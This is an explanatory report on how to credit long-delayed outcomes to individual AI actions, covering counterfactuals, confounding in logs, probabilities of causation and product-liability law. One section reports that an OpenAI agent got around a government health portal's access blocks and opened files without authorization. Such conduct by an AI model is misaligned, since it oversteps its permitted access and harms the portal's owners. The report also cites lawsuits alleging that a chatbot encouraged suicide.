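# Attributing long-delayed real-world outcomes to individual AI actions

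## Actions, outcomes and what it means to credit one with the other

People now ask AI systems for business advice, project plans and help deciding which patients a doctor should see first. The result that matters often arrives months or years later. Attributing such a result means working out how much of it one of the system's actions caused, and how much would have happened anyway.

Developers need to know which actions led to an outcome so that they can correct their systems. When a model writes a program that crashes, automatic tests catch the crash within minutes, and the training process can immediately penalize whatever led to it. But if a model advises a shop owner to drop her oldest supplier and the shop closes two years later, nobody can penalize that advice until somebody traces the closure to it. By then the shop will also have gone through a rent increase, a new competitor and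 a few hundred of the owner's own decisions, and the developer may have retired the model.

In this report, an action is one identifiable thing that an AI system did, such as a recommendation, an edit to a file or a tool call (a request that the system sends to another program). An outcome is the later state of the world that people care about. Credit is the part of an outcome that an action caused. It can be negative, as when advice ruins a firm.

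### An invented adviser

In a hypothetical example with made-up numbers, an AI adviser to small firms tells some of them to cut costs. The outcome is whether a firm is still trading after two years. Half of all the firms are struggling at the start, and 60% of those would survive without the advice. The other half are healthy, and 90% of those would survive without it. The advice raises survival by 5 percentage points in both groups, to 65% and 95%. Survival across all firms is therefore 75% if none get the advice and 80% if all do.

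An analyst in this example cannot look these numbers up and sees only which firms got the advice and which are still open. That is not enough to recover the 5 points, because if the adviser mostly tells struggling firms to cut costs, cost-cutting will look harmful in the records.

### The effect of an action

The usual definition of an effect compares two versions of the same case. Y(1) is what happens to a firm if it gets the advice, and Y(0) is what happens to the same firm if it does not, with 1 for survival and 0 for closure. Statisticians call these the firm's potential outcomes. The effect of the advice on the firm is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). It is +1 if the advice saves the firm, −1 if the advice causes it to close, and 0 if the outcome is the same either way. Holland set out the definition in this form in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) and credited its use for questions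 of causation to Rubin's *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (1974).

An effect in this sense is always relative to an alternative, a point that Holland thought people neglect. Cutting costs may leave a firm better off than doing nothing but worse off than following a good accountant's suggestion. The effect of the advice has no definite value until we specify what the firm would have received instead. For the invented adviser, the alternative is no advice about costs.

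A firm either gets the advice or does not, so one of its two potential outcomes never happens. The missing outcome is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the action been different and everything before it the same. Holland called the fact that we can't observe both outcomes the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference, and he described two ways around it. One is to assume that two cases are alike, or that a single case stays the same from one moment to the next. Anyone who flicks a light switch and concludes that it lit the room relies on this, because they assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark. The assumption is reasonable there but much weaker for another of Holland's examples, a fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme, because nobody can send the same child through the same year on the old one. A firm's situation two years after it gets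 advice is much closer to the child's.

The other way is to estimate the average effect over a group instead of the effect in a single case. The average effect is the mean of the individual effects, and it equals the average of Y(1) over the group minus the average of Y(0). The two averages can come from different firms. If chance decides who gets the advice, the average outcome among the firms that get it estimates the average of Y(1) for the whole group, and the average among the rest estimates the average of Y(0). For the invented adviser that gives 80% − 75%, or 5 points. Medical statisticians call the effect in a single case the individual treatment effect and the mean over the group the average treatment effect, as in *A survey of methodologies on causal inference methods in meta-analyses*. Only the average treatment effect can be estimated without further assumptions about how alike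 the cases are.

An average effect does not show how many individual cases an action helped or harmed. Among 100 struggling firms, a gain of 5 percentage points in the survival rate could mean that the advice rescued five firms and harmed none, or that it rescued fifteen and ruined ten. Either way, 65 firms survive instead of 60, so counting survivors cannot distinguish the two. Holland warned that if effects vary widely, the average may be irrelevant to a particular case, "no matter how carefully we estimate it".

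One trial shows how wide the variation can be. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomized access to a GPT-4 business assistant among Kenyan entrepreneurs and tracked their revenues and profits. According to the appendix, 322 of the 640 entrepreneurs could text the assistant over WhatsApp, and the other 318 got links to business training guides, which they seem not to have used. Over roughly three months, the researchers could not distinguish the average effect from zero. But entrepreneurs who had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the assistant than without it, and those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%. The gain is less certain, because chance would produce a gap that large about 7 times in 100 even if the assistant had no effect on the stronger entrepreneurs.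 Each figure is an average over half of the sample, so neither gives the effect on any one entrepreneur.

Holland also distinguished two questions that people often confuse when they talk about credit: what a given cause does, and what caused a given effect, such as a shop closing. He built his framework for the first question because measurement can help with it, and experiments answer questions of that kind. A developer who wants to penalize whatever closed the shop is asking the second. She can learn from an experiment how much a certain kind of advice lowers shops' chances of survival on average, and she can act on that without learning whether the advice closed this particular shop.

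### What gets the credit

So it matters what she is trying to credit. It might be one action, such as the message the adviser sent to one bakery on one Tuesday. Credit for a single action is an individual effect, which nobody can observe.

What gets credited with an outcome might be a type of action, such as all messages that recommend cutting costs. An average effect makes sense for a type, but only if the actions in it are really the same treatment. Rubin's stable unit treatment value assumption makes this condition explicit. *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, a paper in epidemiology, explains that each individual must have a single potential outcome under each exposure. That fails if one label covers several versions of the treatment. "Cut costs" could mean "renegotiate the lease" in one message and "dismiss the bookkeeper" in the next, and a firm that would survive the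 first might not survive the second. The average effect of 5 points would then describe the mixture of messages that this adviser happened to send, and a later model with the same label and a different mixture could have a quite different effect. The assumption also fails if treating one case changes the outcome of another. If lower costs let one bakery undercut the bakery across the road, the advice to the first affects the second.

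Sorting actions into types is hard. Otis and colleagues grouped their assistant's recommendations into categories, and the most frequent included community engagement (59 occurrences), market research (51) and loyalty programs (41). But market research for a milk seller may have little in common with market research for someone who supplies T-shirts to a school.

Credit might instead go to a whole model version, meaning everything that one trained model does wherever people use it. The Kenyan trial credited something close to this, GPT-4 combined with the WhatsApp channel and the researchers' instructions to the model. A version is the easiest of these to test, because an experimenter only has to decide who has access, but the result gives little guidance on what to change. The researchers found that the gap between strong and weak entrepreneurs seemed to come from which advice they chose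 to carry out, rather than from the questions they asked or the advice they received. Some of what the trial credits to the assistant therefore depends on the entrepreneurs' judgment.

### When later choices are part of the effect

Between an action and a delayed outcome, people do other things, some of them because of the action. *Decomposition and Interpretation of Treatment Effects in Settings with Delayed Outcomes* (Bugni, Canay and McBride, 2024) uses as one example how Airbnb, the lodging platform, values a booking. The action is a guest's booking, and the outcome is the revenue from that guest over the next 365 days. In between, the guest may cancel or leave a review. The total effect of the booking includes the effects of any changes it causes in those later actions. A partial effect compares booking with not booking for a guest whose later actions are the same in both cases, so there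 is one partial effect for each combination of later actions. Bugni and colleagues call any weighted average of these partial effects a direct effect, provided that no weight is negative and the weights add up to one.

One of the Kenyan conversations shows how long the chain can get. A milk seller asked the assistant what else to sell, got five suggestions, and picked the fifth, other dairy products. The seller then had trouble finding a supplier, and customers did not like the new products. After two more rounds of advice, the seller reported that yoghurt had not worked and asked again. The assistant suggested cheese, home delivery and milk-based snacks, among other things, and the seller asked for more on the snacks. The total effect of the first list of suggestions includes the failed yoghurt, whatever came of the snacks, and part of the effect of the assistant's later messages. Adding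 up the total effects of every message would therefore count the same gain or loss more than once.

The invented adviser can put numbers on the distinction. Suppose that owners who set out to cut costs sometimes go on to lay off their only salesperson. Without the advice 20% of owners do this, and with the advice 60% do. Suppose too that the owners who do it are otherwise no different from the rest. Two-year survival then looks like this:

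| | Keeps the salesperson | Lays the salesperson off |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the advice | 86% | 76% |
| Does not get it | 77% | 67% |

Within either column, the staffing decision is fixed and the advice adds 9 points to survival. But the advice also makes lay-offs more common by 40 percentage points, and each lay-off lowers survival by 10 points, which subtracts 0.4 × 10 = 4 points. The total effect is 9 − 4 = 5 points, the same as before. The general formula in Bugni and colleagues likewise adds the direct effect to the change in later choices multiplied by the effect of those choices. It includes a further term if the people who make a given later choice differ from those who do not.

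The two effects can have opposite signs. If a lay-off lowered survival by 25 points instead of 10, the advice would still add 9 points for every firm whose staffing stayed the same, but it would lower survival overall by one point (9 − 0.4 × 25 = −1).

Which of the two should be called credit depends on the decision at hand, and Bugni and colleagues leave that open. Someone deciding whether to offer the adviser at all wants the total effect, because it includes how real owners react. Someone trying to improve the adviser wants to know the 9 and the 4 separately, since a warning about lay-offs might save the 4. The total effect is much easier to measure. Randomizing the advice is enough to estimate it, but doesn't make the owners' later choices random, which makes the 9 and the 4 hard to separate. Analysts often try to get around this by adding the later choices to a regression as controls.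 Bugni and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate can be negative even when the first action helps under every possible combination of later choices. This is ruled out only when the later choices are yes-or-no and no two of them can occur together. Comparing only cases with exactly the same combination of later choices gives the right sign, provided those choices are as good as random.

### Two uses for credit

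One use of attribution is in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding and penalizing its behaviour. The policy is the rule that turns situations into actions, and in current AI systems it is the trained model. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, such as working on a programming problem from first reading to submitted answer. After each episode, the training process computes a single number, the reward, and adjusts the model to make the actions in well-rewarded episodes more likely and those in badly rewarded episodes less likely. For the invented adviser, an episode might be a ten-minute conversation. The natural reward is the firm's survival, which is known only two years later. Whether developers should train on such outcomes at all is disputed.

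The other use is deciding whether to keep a system in service. This requires less, because it is enough to know the whole version's average effect compared with whatever would replace it. Companies already run experiments of this kind, but over much shorter periods. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, tested an AI assistant for its customer service staff from 23 January to 19 February 2024. The experiment covered 5,940 newer agents and about 2.56 million chats, and on 20 February the company launched the assistant to all agents. The test may have informed that decision, but it could have provided only four weeks of outcomes. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) found in field experiments, also at a large online retailer, that several uses of generative AI increased sales. It states that the experiments measured immediate effects and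 cannot show later changes in customers' trust or loyalty.

A system does not earn credit for an outcome by predicting it accurately. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that a system's forecasts may be accurate but useless for improving outcomes. For example, an adviser could predict very accurately which firms will fail and still give every one of them useless advice.

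An estimate can also be good enough for deciding whether to keep offering a system and close to useless for training it. If a trial put the invented adviser's effect at 5 points, that would be a fair reason to keep offering it, at least if nothing better were available. But if the same estimate were used as a training reward, a message that rescued a firm and a message that ruined one would both receive 5 points.

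## Confounding in records of what an AI did and what followed

A developer that has never run an experiment can still use its records, most obviously by comparing firms that got a piece of advice with firms that did not.

Suppose the adviser recommends cutting costs to 80% of struggling firms and 20% of healthy ones. With 500 firms of each kind, the records after two years look like this:

| | Survivors among firms that got the advice | Survivors among firms that did not |
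|---|---|---|
| Struggling | 260 of 400 (65%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Healthy | 95 of 100 (95%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| All firms | 355 of 500 (71%) | 420 of 500 (84%) |

Firms that got the AI's advice survived 13 percentage points less often than firms that didn't. But among struggling firms, those that got the advice survived 5 points more often, and the same was true among healthy firms. The overall comparison is misleading because 80% of the advised firms were struggling from the start, against 20% of the others, and struggling firms are 30 points less likely to survive with or without the advice. This difference lowers the advised group's survival rate by 0.6 × 30 = 18 points relative to the others, and the advice raises it by 5, which leaves the 13-point gap.

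A firm's starting condition is a confounder here because it influences both which action the adviser takes and how the firm fares. The more sharply the adviser targets struggling firms, the worse its advice looks. If it sent the advice to 90% of struggling firms and 10% of healthy ones, the same 5-point benefit would look like a 19-point harm. A developer who used that figure as a training penalty would train the adviser to withhold advice that helps firms survive.

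She can recover the right answer by comparing firms of the same kind. She finds the difference in survival between firms that got the advice and firms that didn't, separately for struggling firms (5 points) and healthy firms (5 points), then averages the two differences, weighted by how common each kind of firm is. This requires that some firms of each kind got the advice and some didn't. It also requires that, among firms of the same kind, those that got the advice didn't differ from the others in any other way that affects survival. Statisticians call the second condition unconfoundedness, and no analysis of the records alone can confirm it.

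Now suppose that owners upload their accounts, the adviser reads them, and the developer deletes them afterwards for privacy. The adviser's choices still depend on each firm's condition, but the only trace of that condition in the log is whether the owner complained about money in the chat, which 80% of struggling owners and 20% of healthy ones do. Comparing only firms with the same entry partly adjusts for financial trouble and reduces the apparent harm from 13 points to 8, but her estimate still has the wrong sign.

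### Advice that responds to earlier advice

Advisers usually speak to a client more than once, and their later recommendations depend on how things have gone. Suppose an adviser can send an opening message and a follow-up six months later, both recommending cuts. For simplicity, ignore the firms' starting condition and assume that a random half of them get the opening message. Without a follow-up, the opening message raises survival by 5 percentage points. It also reduces the share of firms short of cash at six months from 50% to 40%. A shortage lowers survival by 30 points, so 3 of the 5 points come from preventing shortages.

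The follow-up adds 4 points for any firm that gets it. The adviser sends it to 80% of the firms that are short of cash by then and to 20% of the rest. The two messages together are therefore worth 9 points. Here is what an analyst would find if she compared firms that got both messages with firms that got neither:

| Method | Estimated effect of both messages |
|---|---|
| Ignore the cash position | −10 points |
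| Compare only firms in the same cash position | +6 points |
| Inverse-probability weighting | +9 points |

A firm's cash position is both a confounder for the follow-up and a result of the opening message, so the analyst goes wrong whether she leaves it out or adjusts for it in the ordinary way. Leaving it out repeats the earlier mistake, because the follow-up goes mostly to firms in trouble. Comparing firms in the same cash position would fix this if there were only one message, but here it removes from the estimate the 3 points that the opening message added by preventing shortages.

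Even the 6 points may be too high. A firm that ran short of cash despite good advice probably has worse problems than one that ran short without it. Comparing the two therefore makes the opening message look worse than it was, even though it was assigned at random.

Inverse-probability weighting adjusts for cash position without holding it fixed. Each firm is weighted by 1 divided by the probability that it would get the message it actually got. Firms short of cash had an 80% chance of getting the follow-up, so each one that got it counts as 1.25 firms. Firms with enough cash had a 20% chance, so each one that got it counts as 5. Of 500 firms that got the opening message, 200 are short of cash, and 160 of those get the follow-up. The other 300 have enough cash, and 60 of those get it. After weighting, the 160 count as 200 and the 60 count as 300, which matches the split that the opening message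 produced. The weighted group's average outcome therefore estimates how all 500 firms would have done on average if every one had got the follow-up.

With a longer series of messages, the analyst multiplies the probabilities together. As before, she needs to know everything the adviser was responding to at each step. The weights can also become very large. A firm that got a message the adviser sends to only 2% of such firms counts as 50 firms, so one closure can change the estimate substantially.

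In a conversation, the user and the AI influence each other within minutes. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) describes a hypothetical experiment on civility in which a therapist and an internet troll are randomly assigned to the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms the exchange and the troll escalates it, so they have very different conversations because of who they are. Randomizing the chatbot gives the effect of being assigned to it, but isolating the effect of rudeness, or of any one later message, requires further assumptions or a design that intervenes on the messages themselves. Similarly, an experienced shop owner might push back on a weak suggestion and get a better one. If her shop survives, an analysis of the record will tend to attribute the effect of her experience to the better suggestion.

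### What a log of an AI system contains

An AI adviser is easier to study than a human one because everything about a client that influences its advice can be recorded. A human consultant may change his advice because of a client's tone of voice or the state of the shop floor, which no file contains. A language model's output depends on the text (or other input) it receives and on random sampling. So if the developer keeps that input in full, including uploaded files, stored memories and search results, nothing else about the firm can have influenced which message the adviser sent. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) relies on a similar property, and describes it as natural for systems whose behaviour is determined by their input and internal randomness "rather than by who is asking". Because the output is sampled, a developer could also in principle know the probability of each message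 instead of estimating it.

Even a complete record is hard to use, because no two conversations are the same. If the developer sorts firms into struggling and healthy, each group will contain many firms, but if she sorts them by the full text of their conversations, each group will contain only one. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) describes this difficulty for recommendation systems and chatbots, which tailor content to the user and vary it in many ways at once. The developer therefore has to summarize the conversations, and her summary may leave out whatever the adviser was responding to.

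The bigger gap in these records concerns users, who may choose a model for reasons the log doesn't contain. Business owners who fear for their companies might pay for the strongest model, and its logs would then show a disproportionate number of failures. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* analyses cases like this, where a hidden state of the user affects both the choice of model and the outcome. It concludes that experimental outcomes, together with simulated outputs from the models users did not choose, are enough to identify the model's effect. Under the paper's assumptions, ordinary usage logs then make the estimate more precise but don't help identify the effect.

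Owners also decide whether to follow the advice. An owner who has privately heard that her biggest customer is leaving may cut costs for that reason and then close. In the records, she will appear to have followed the advice and failed. Keeping the adviser's whole input does not remove this confounding, because she acted on information the adviser never had. The developer can still study the effect of sending the advice, but the effect of following it is much harder to estimate.

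Records often don't show whether anyone acted on an AI's advice. Tannenbaum's *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 317 recorded conversations with AI assistants and found 67 in which someone was looking for something to buy, most often a place to stay. The assistant suggested options or places to buy in 52 of them. In 49 of the 67, the user sent no further message about the purchase. The other 18 contained 47 later messages, in which no user reported a purchase, committed to one or gave up the idea. Tannenbaum notes that people may still have bought something without the transcripts showing it. The sample is small, his company selected it for commercial relevance, and a single AI assistant labelled it with no independent human check, so I would not rely on the exact proportions.

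### Checking the records against experiments

Researchers can measure how much error these problems cause in practice by taking a randomized experiment, hiding the control group, estimating the effect from the remaining data, and comparing that estimate with the experiment's result. The most thorough tests of this kind come from online advertising. Advertising is also a fair analogue of the adviser, because a machine-learning system predicts how each person will respond to an ad and those predictions help decide who sees it.

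*Measuring the Effects of Advertising* (Lewis, Rao and Reiley, 2015) describes a one-day campaign on Yahoo! after which people who had seen the ad appeared to search for the brand twice as often as usual. People in the control group, who had seen an unrelated ad, showed almost the same increase. The ad itself raised searches by only 5.1%. People who are online more on a given day see more ads and also do more of everything else online. In another Yahoo! experiment, on about 1.6 million customers of a retailer, comparing people who saw the ads with people who did not gave an effect three times as large as the experiment's, with the opposite sign. Heavy Yahoo! users bought less at that retailer whether or not they saw the ads. Sales vary so much between customers that even slight differences between the groups can outweigh the effect of an ad.

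A user who does what an AI adviser recommended might have done it anyway, and search advertising has the same problem. Someone who searches for "ebay shoes" will probably buy shoes on eBay whether or not they see an eBay ad. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis tested eBay's search ads with an experiment that randomized across 210 media markets and compared how the markets changed. According to Lewis and colleagues, the experiment led the three researchers to estimate that eBay, their employer, had been wasting tens of millions of dollars a year. Similarly, a business owner who had already decided to cut costs before asking an AI for advice would probably have cut them without it.

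Better data and methods help in some cases. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) applied a range of standard adjustments, including matching and weighting, to each of 15 randomized Facebook campaigns. It measured lift, the percentage by which an ad raised purchases among the people who saw it. In one retailer's campaign with 25.5 million users, the experiment gave a lift of 73%. Comparing people who saw the ad with people who did not gave 316%, matching them on age and gender gave 222%, and the best method with the richest data gave 74%.

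Good data seemed to solve the problem in that campaign, but it did not in others. In one, the true lift was 2.4% and the closest estimate from any method was 1,306%. Only 6.6% of eligible users saw that ad, which the researchers suspect gave the delivery system wide latitude to select the most likely buyers. In another campaign, almost all the methods gave estimates that were too low, so an analyst could not correct the bias by lowering every estimate by a standard amount.

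Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the exercise on 663 Facebook experiments, with more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. One method, propensity score matching, grouped people by their predicted probability of seeing the ad and compared viewers with non-viewers inside each group. The other, double machine learning, also predicted how likely each person was to buy and used both predictions to correct the comparison. The median lifts were:

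| What the user did | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The newer method does better but still overstates the median effect about fivefold for the late steps, which matter most to the advertiser. The researchers think this is more a "data problem" than a "model problem". Facebook runs an auction each time it has space for an ad, and it does not keep everything that went into each auction, so nobody can reconstruct why one person saw the ad and another did not. The 2018 study also supports this view, because for some of its campaigns the missing information would have had to explain more than all the recorded variables combined.

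If that diagnosis is right, an AI developer could do better than Facebook by keeping the adviser's full input, which is far smaller than the record of billions of auctions. That would deal with the adviser's side of the selection, but not with who consults the adviser or who acts on its advice. The example of Yahoo!'s heavy users shows that this kind of selection can reverse the sign of an estimated effect.

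## The missing counterfactual in a single case

Suppose the developer runs an experiment instead of relying on records. She sends the cost-cutting advice to a random subset of a very large number of firms and tracks all of them. After two years, 80% of the advised firms have survived, compared with 75% of the others. The owner of a surviving bakery that received the advice asks her whether it saved the business.

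The experiment can't show whether the advice saved this bakery, because nobody saw the same bakery go without it. It can only put the probability within a range. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl 2013, first published in 2000) derives that range for the probability of necessity, which is the probability that the outcome would not have happened without the action, given that the action happened and the outcome followed. For the bakery, this is the probability that a firm that got the advice and survived would otherwise have closed.

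The range comes from counting. Any 1,000 firms divide into four kinds, and the experiment leaves open how many there are of each. Here are the two extremes:

| Kind of firm | If the advice ruins no firm | If the advice saves as many firms as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Survives either way | 750 | 550 |
| Survives only with the advice | 50 | 250 |
| Survives only without the advice | 0 | 200 |
| Closes either way | 200 | 0 |

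Both columns give 800 survivors if every firm gets the advice and 750 if none does, so both fit the experiment perfectly. The advice saved 50 of the 800 advised survivors in the first column, which is 6.25%, and 250 of them in the second, which is 31.25%. If p₁ is the survival rate with the advice and p₀ the rate without it, the general formula is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁,

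with zero as the lower limit if p₁ is smaller than p₀. Tian and Pearl showed that these limits are the tightest possible, so a larger experiment of the same kind would not narrow them.

If we also assume that the advice never ruins a firm that would have survived without it, the first column is the true one and the answer is exactly 6.25%. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It is hard to defend for business advice, given that the weaker entrepreneurs in the Kenyan trial did worse with the assistant, and it can't be tested with the survival rates.

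The range is still informative for the bakery's owner, because even at the upper end, the bakery would more likely than not have survived without the advice.

The same experiment cannot show whether the advice caused a particular advised shop to close. Of the 200 advised firms that closed, the advice ruined none in the first column and all 200 in the second. The probability that the advice closed this shop could therefore be anything from 0% to 100%, even though the experiment proves that the advice helps on average.

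### Narrowing the range

Knowing more about the firm can help. If the bakery was healthy at the start, its chance of survival was 90% without the advice and 95% with it, and the formula gives a range of 5.3% to 10.5%. If it was struggling, with chances of 60% and 65%, the range is 7.7% to 61.5%, so the developer can no longer tell the owner that the bakery would probably have survived anyway.

*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) showed that background facts can also narrow the range for all firms together. Splitting the invented firms into struggling and healthy doesn't change the overall range, but another split can. Suppose the developer discovers that a quarter of all firms had already missed a loan payment, and that these survive 30% of the time without the advice and 35% with it, while the rest survive 90% and 95% of the time. The advice can't have saved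 more than 35% of the first group, because no more than that survive, or more than 10% of the rest, because only 10% would have failed without it. That caps the saved firms at 16.25% of the total and lowers the upper limit from 31.25% to about 20%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows Tian and Pearl's limits by adding partial knowledge of which variables influence which.

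Ordinary records mislead on their own but can be valuable when combined with an experiment. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In the experiment, 16 of 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of 1,000 die without it, so the drug seems to account for only 2 of the 16 deaths. In the records of patients who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. The experiment implies that 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if none had taken the drug. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths, so both users who died would have lived without the drug, and the probability of necessity is 100%. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, and the argument requires that both studies sample the same population.

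When the invented adviser chose which firms to advise, it mostly picked struggling ones, and 355 of the 500 it advised survived. Combining those records with the experiment shows that the advice saved between 25 and 170 of the 355, or 7% to 48%. This range differs from the 6.25% to 31.25% for firms picked at random because it describes the firms that the adviser selects in real use.

### Two causes of one outcome

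Suppose the developer could somehow see every counterfactual for one firm. She might still not know how much credit to give.

Suppose the adviser tells a shop owner to drop her only reliable supplier, and in the same month her landlord ends the lease. Either event alone would have closed the shop, so the closure is overdetermined. The shop would have closed without the advice, so the effect of the advice is zero, and by the same reasoning so is the effect of losing the lease. Yet the shop would still be open if neither had happened.

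Joint causes, where neither is sufficient alone, create the opposite problem. Suppose a bakery survives because the adviser told its owner to apply for a public loan and the government had just opened the loan scheme. If either had been missing, the bakery would have closed. Each therefore has an effect of +1, and the effects add up to 2 even though only one bakery was saved.

To make the shares add up, people need a rule for dividing them. The best known is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing what a group of players achieves together. A cause's share is the average change it makes to the outcome when the causes are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. For the bakery, the first cause added changes nothing and the second saves the firm, so the advice and the loan scheme get half each. For the shop, the first cause closes it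 and the second changes nothing, so each again gets half.

The advice gets half the credit in both cases, but without it the bakery would have failed, while the shop's outcome would have been the same. A developer who knew only the advice's share of the credit could not tell which case she was looking at.

The division of credit also depends on how finely someone lists the causes. If the bakery's rescue needed a bank officer to approve the loan, adding the officer to the list cuts the adviser's share from a half to a third, although nothing about the bakery has changed. And the rule requires knowing what would have happened under every combination of causes. Ten causes have 1,024 combinations, only one of which actually happens. Some learning algorithms divide credit by Shapley values, but they work on tasks that a computer can repeat.

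### Tracing a recorded chain

Some single cases can be attributed without statistics. The Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that in June 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out a task by itself) accessed files on an Australian government portal without authorization. The portal publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending, and when the portal refused some of its requests, it found a way around the blocks.

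Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails the government tabled in parliament, dates the access to the early morning of 19 June, Australian time. Nobody seems to have noticed it then. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI began a wider review of its models' behaviour after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. By 12 August OpenAI had documented the Medicare access, and it emailed the responsible agency on 10 September.

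Almost three months passed before the Australian government heard from OpenAI, but the delay did not make the attribution less clear. The chain from the agent's requests to the opened files was short, and OpenAI had kept a record of it. The agent had also created a small test file on the government's server, which was a signature, meaning a trace that hardly anything else could have produced. To attribute the file to the agent, we only have to assume that it would not have appeared by itself. This is the same reasoning as in Holland's light switch example, and it is just as safe here. A developer can sometimes also rerun the agent from a saved state to see whether it does the same thing again.

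Most of the public detail comes from OpenAI's own review, but Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, confirmed the weakness in its portal. The government began a forensic investigation.

A recorded chain of events stops being useful once the consequences pass through many people's decisions. The access led to a taskforce and a review, and Information Age reports that it strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. If that law passes, the log of 19 June will not show how much the agent contributed to it, because ministers had other reasons to want such a law.

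### When the chain runs through a person's life

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the chain of events is long and diffuse, though much of it is in writing. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, soon discussed suicidal thoughts with it, and died by suicide in 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They claim that the product was defective, that it encouraged their son and gave him instructions, and that OpenAI failed to warn parents of known dangers.

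In November 2025, OpenAI responded in court that a full reading of the chats shows that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Claims Journal, 2025). It said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. It also blamed his "misuse" of the product, as Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, and cited messages in which he wrote that people he had turned to ignored him. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" and said that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

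OpenAI's answer combines two different arguments. His earlier suicidal thoughts support the claim that he might have died even without ChatGPT, so ChatGPT may not have been a necessary cause. The points about his misuse and the people who ignored him concern how to divide responsibility among several causes, and they could matter even if ChatGPT was necessary. The chat logs can't settle the first argument because they contain only what he and the chatbot wrote. They don't show what he would have done with a safer chatbot or with none, which are two separate counterfactuals.

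No ruling has resolved this. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, joined the Raine case with eleven others against OpenAI and paused them all until a trial judge took over. In late May, National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) listed four legal questions that courts had not settled, among them whether a chatbot is a product at all. OpenAI has described ChatGPT in its filings as a service, which product liability law traditionally does not cover.

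Another suit shows that one set of conversations can raise separate causal questions. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and his estate claims that neither death would have happened "but for" his relationship with ChatGPT. "But for" is the legal test of necessity. His mother's estate is suing separately, and OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss or halt the son's case because the two overlap. The judge refused in April 2026, writing that whether the chatbot caused the mother's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

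### How courts decide anyway

A court has to decide a case even when the counterfactual is missing. In civil cases, many courts ask whether the cause was "more probable than not", and Tian and Pearl note that courts have often turned this into a rule about relative risk, the rate of harm with the exposure divided by the rate without it. If the risk more than doubles and there is no confounding, the probability of necessity must be above 50%. But the probability of necessity can also be above 50% when the risk less than doubles. In the invented drug lawsuit, the experiment's relative risk was 16/14, or about 1.14, but the drug had certainly killed the two users who died, so a court that required a doubled risk would have rejected a correct claim.

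European law now goes further by telling courts when to presume a cause. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the older rules on defective products and explicitly covers software. As corrected in May 2026, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states must write its rules into national law.

By default, the claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But Article 10 requires courts to presume the link once the claimant has proved that the product is defective and that the damage is typical of that defect. Courts must also presume the defect, the link or both if proving them is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, and the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions. If a defendant fails to disclose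 relevant evidence when the rules require it, the court presumes the defect, which should give AI companies a reason to keep usable logs.

According to the legal news site Mondaq, one precedent is a 2017 judgment on a Sanofi Pasteur vaccine, in which the EU's Court of Justice allowed national courts to presume causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence even without scientific consensus.

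A presumption decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. It adds no evidence, so a developer would be wrong to treat a judgment based on one as a measurement of what her system did. The directive also sets no percentage for "likely". If it means more than 50%, a range like the struggling bakery's, where the probability of necessity is between 8% and 62%, doesn't show whether a claimant has met the test.

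The directive's convention for joint causes is very different from Shapley's. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover the full amount from any one of them. A third party's contribution does not reduce a company's liability, but the injured person's own fault may reduce or eliminate it. So a defendant could not reduce its liability by showing that other people had ignored a user's pleas for help. The directive does not apply to Raine's case, which is in California.

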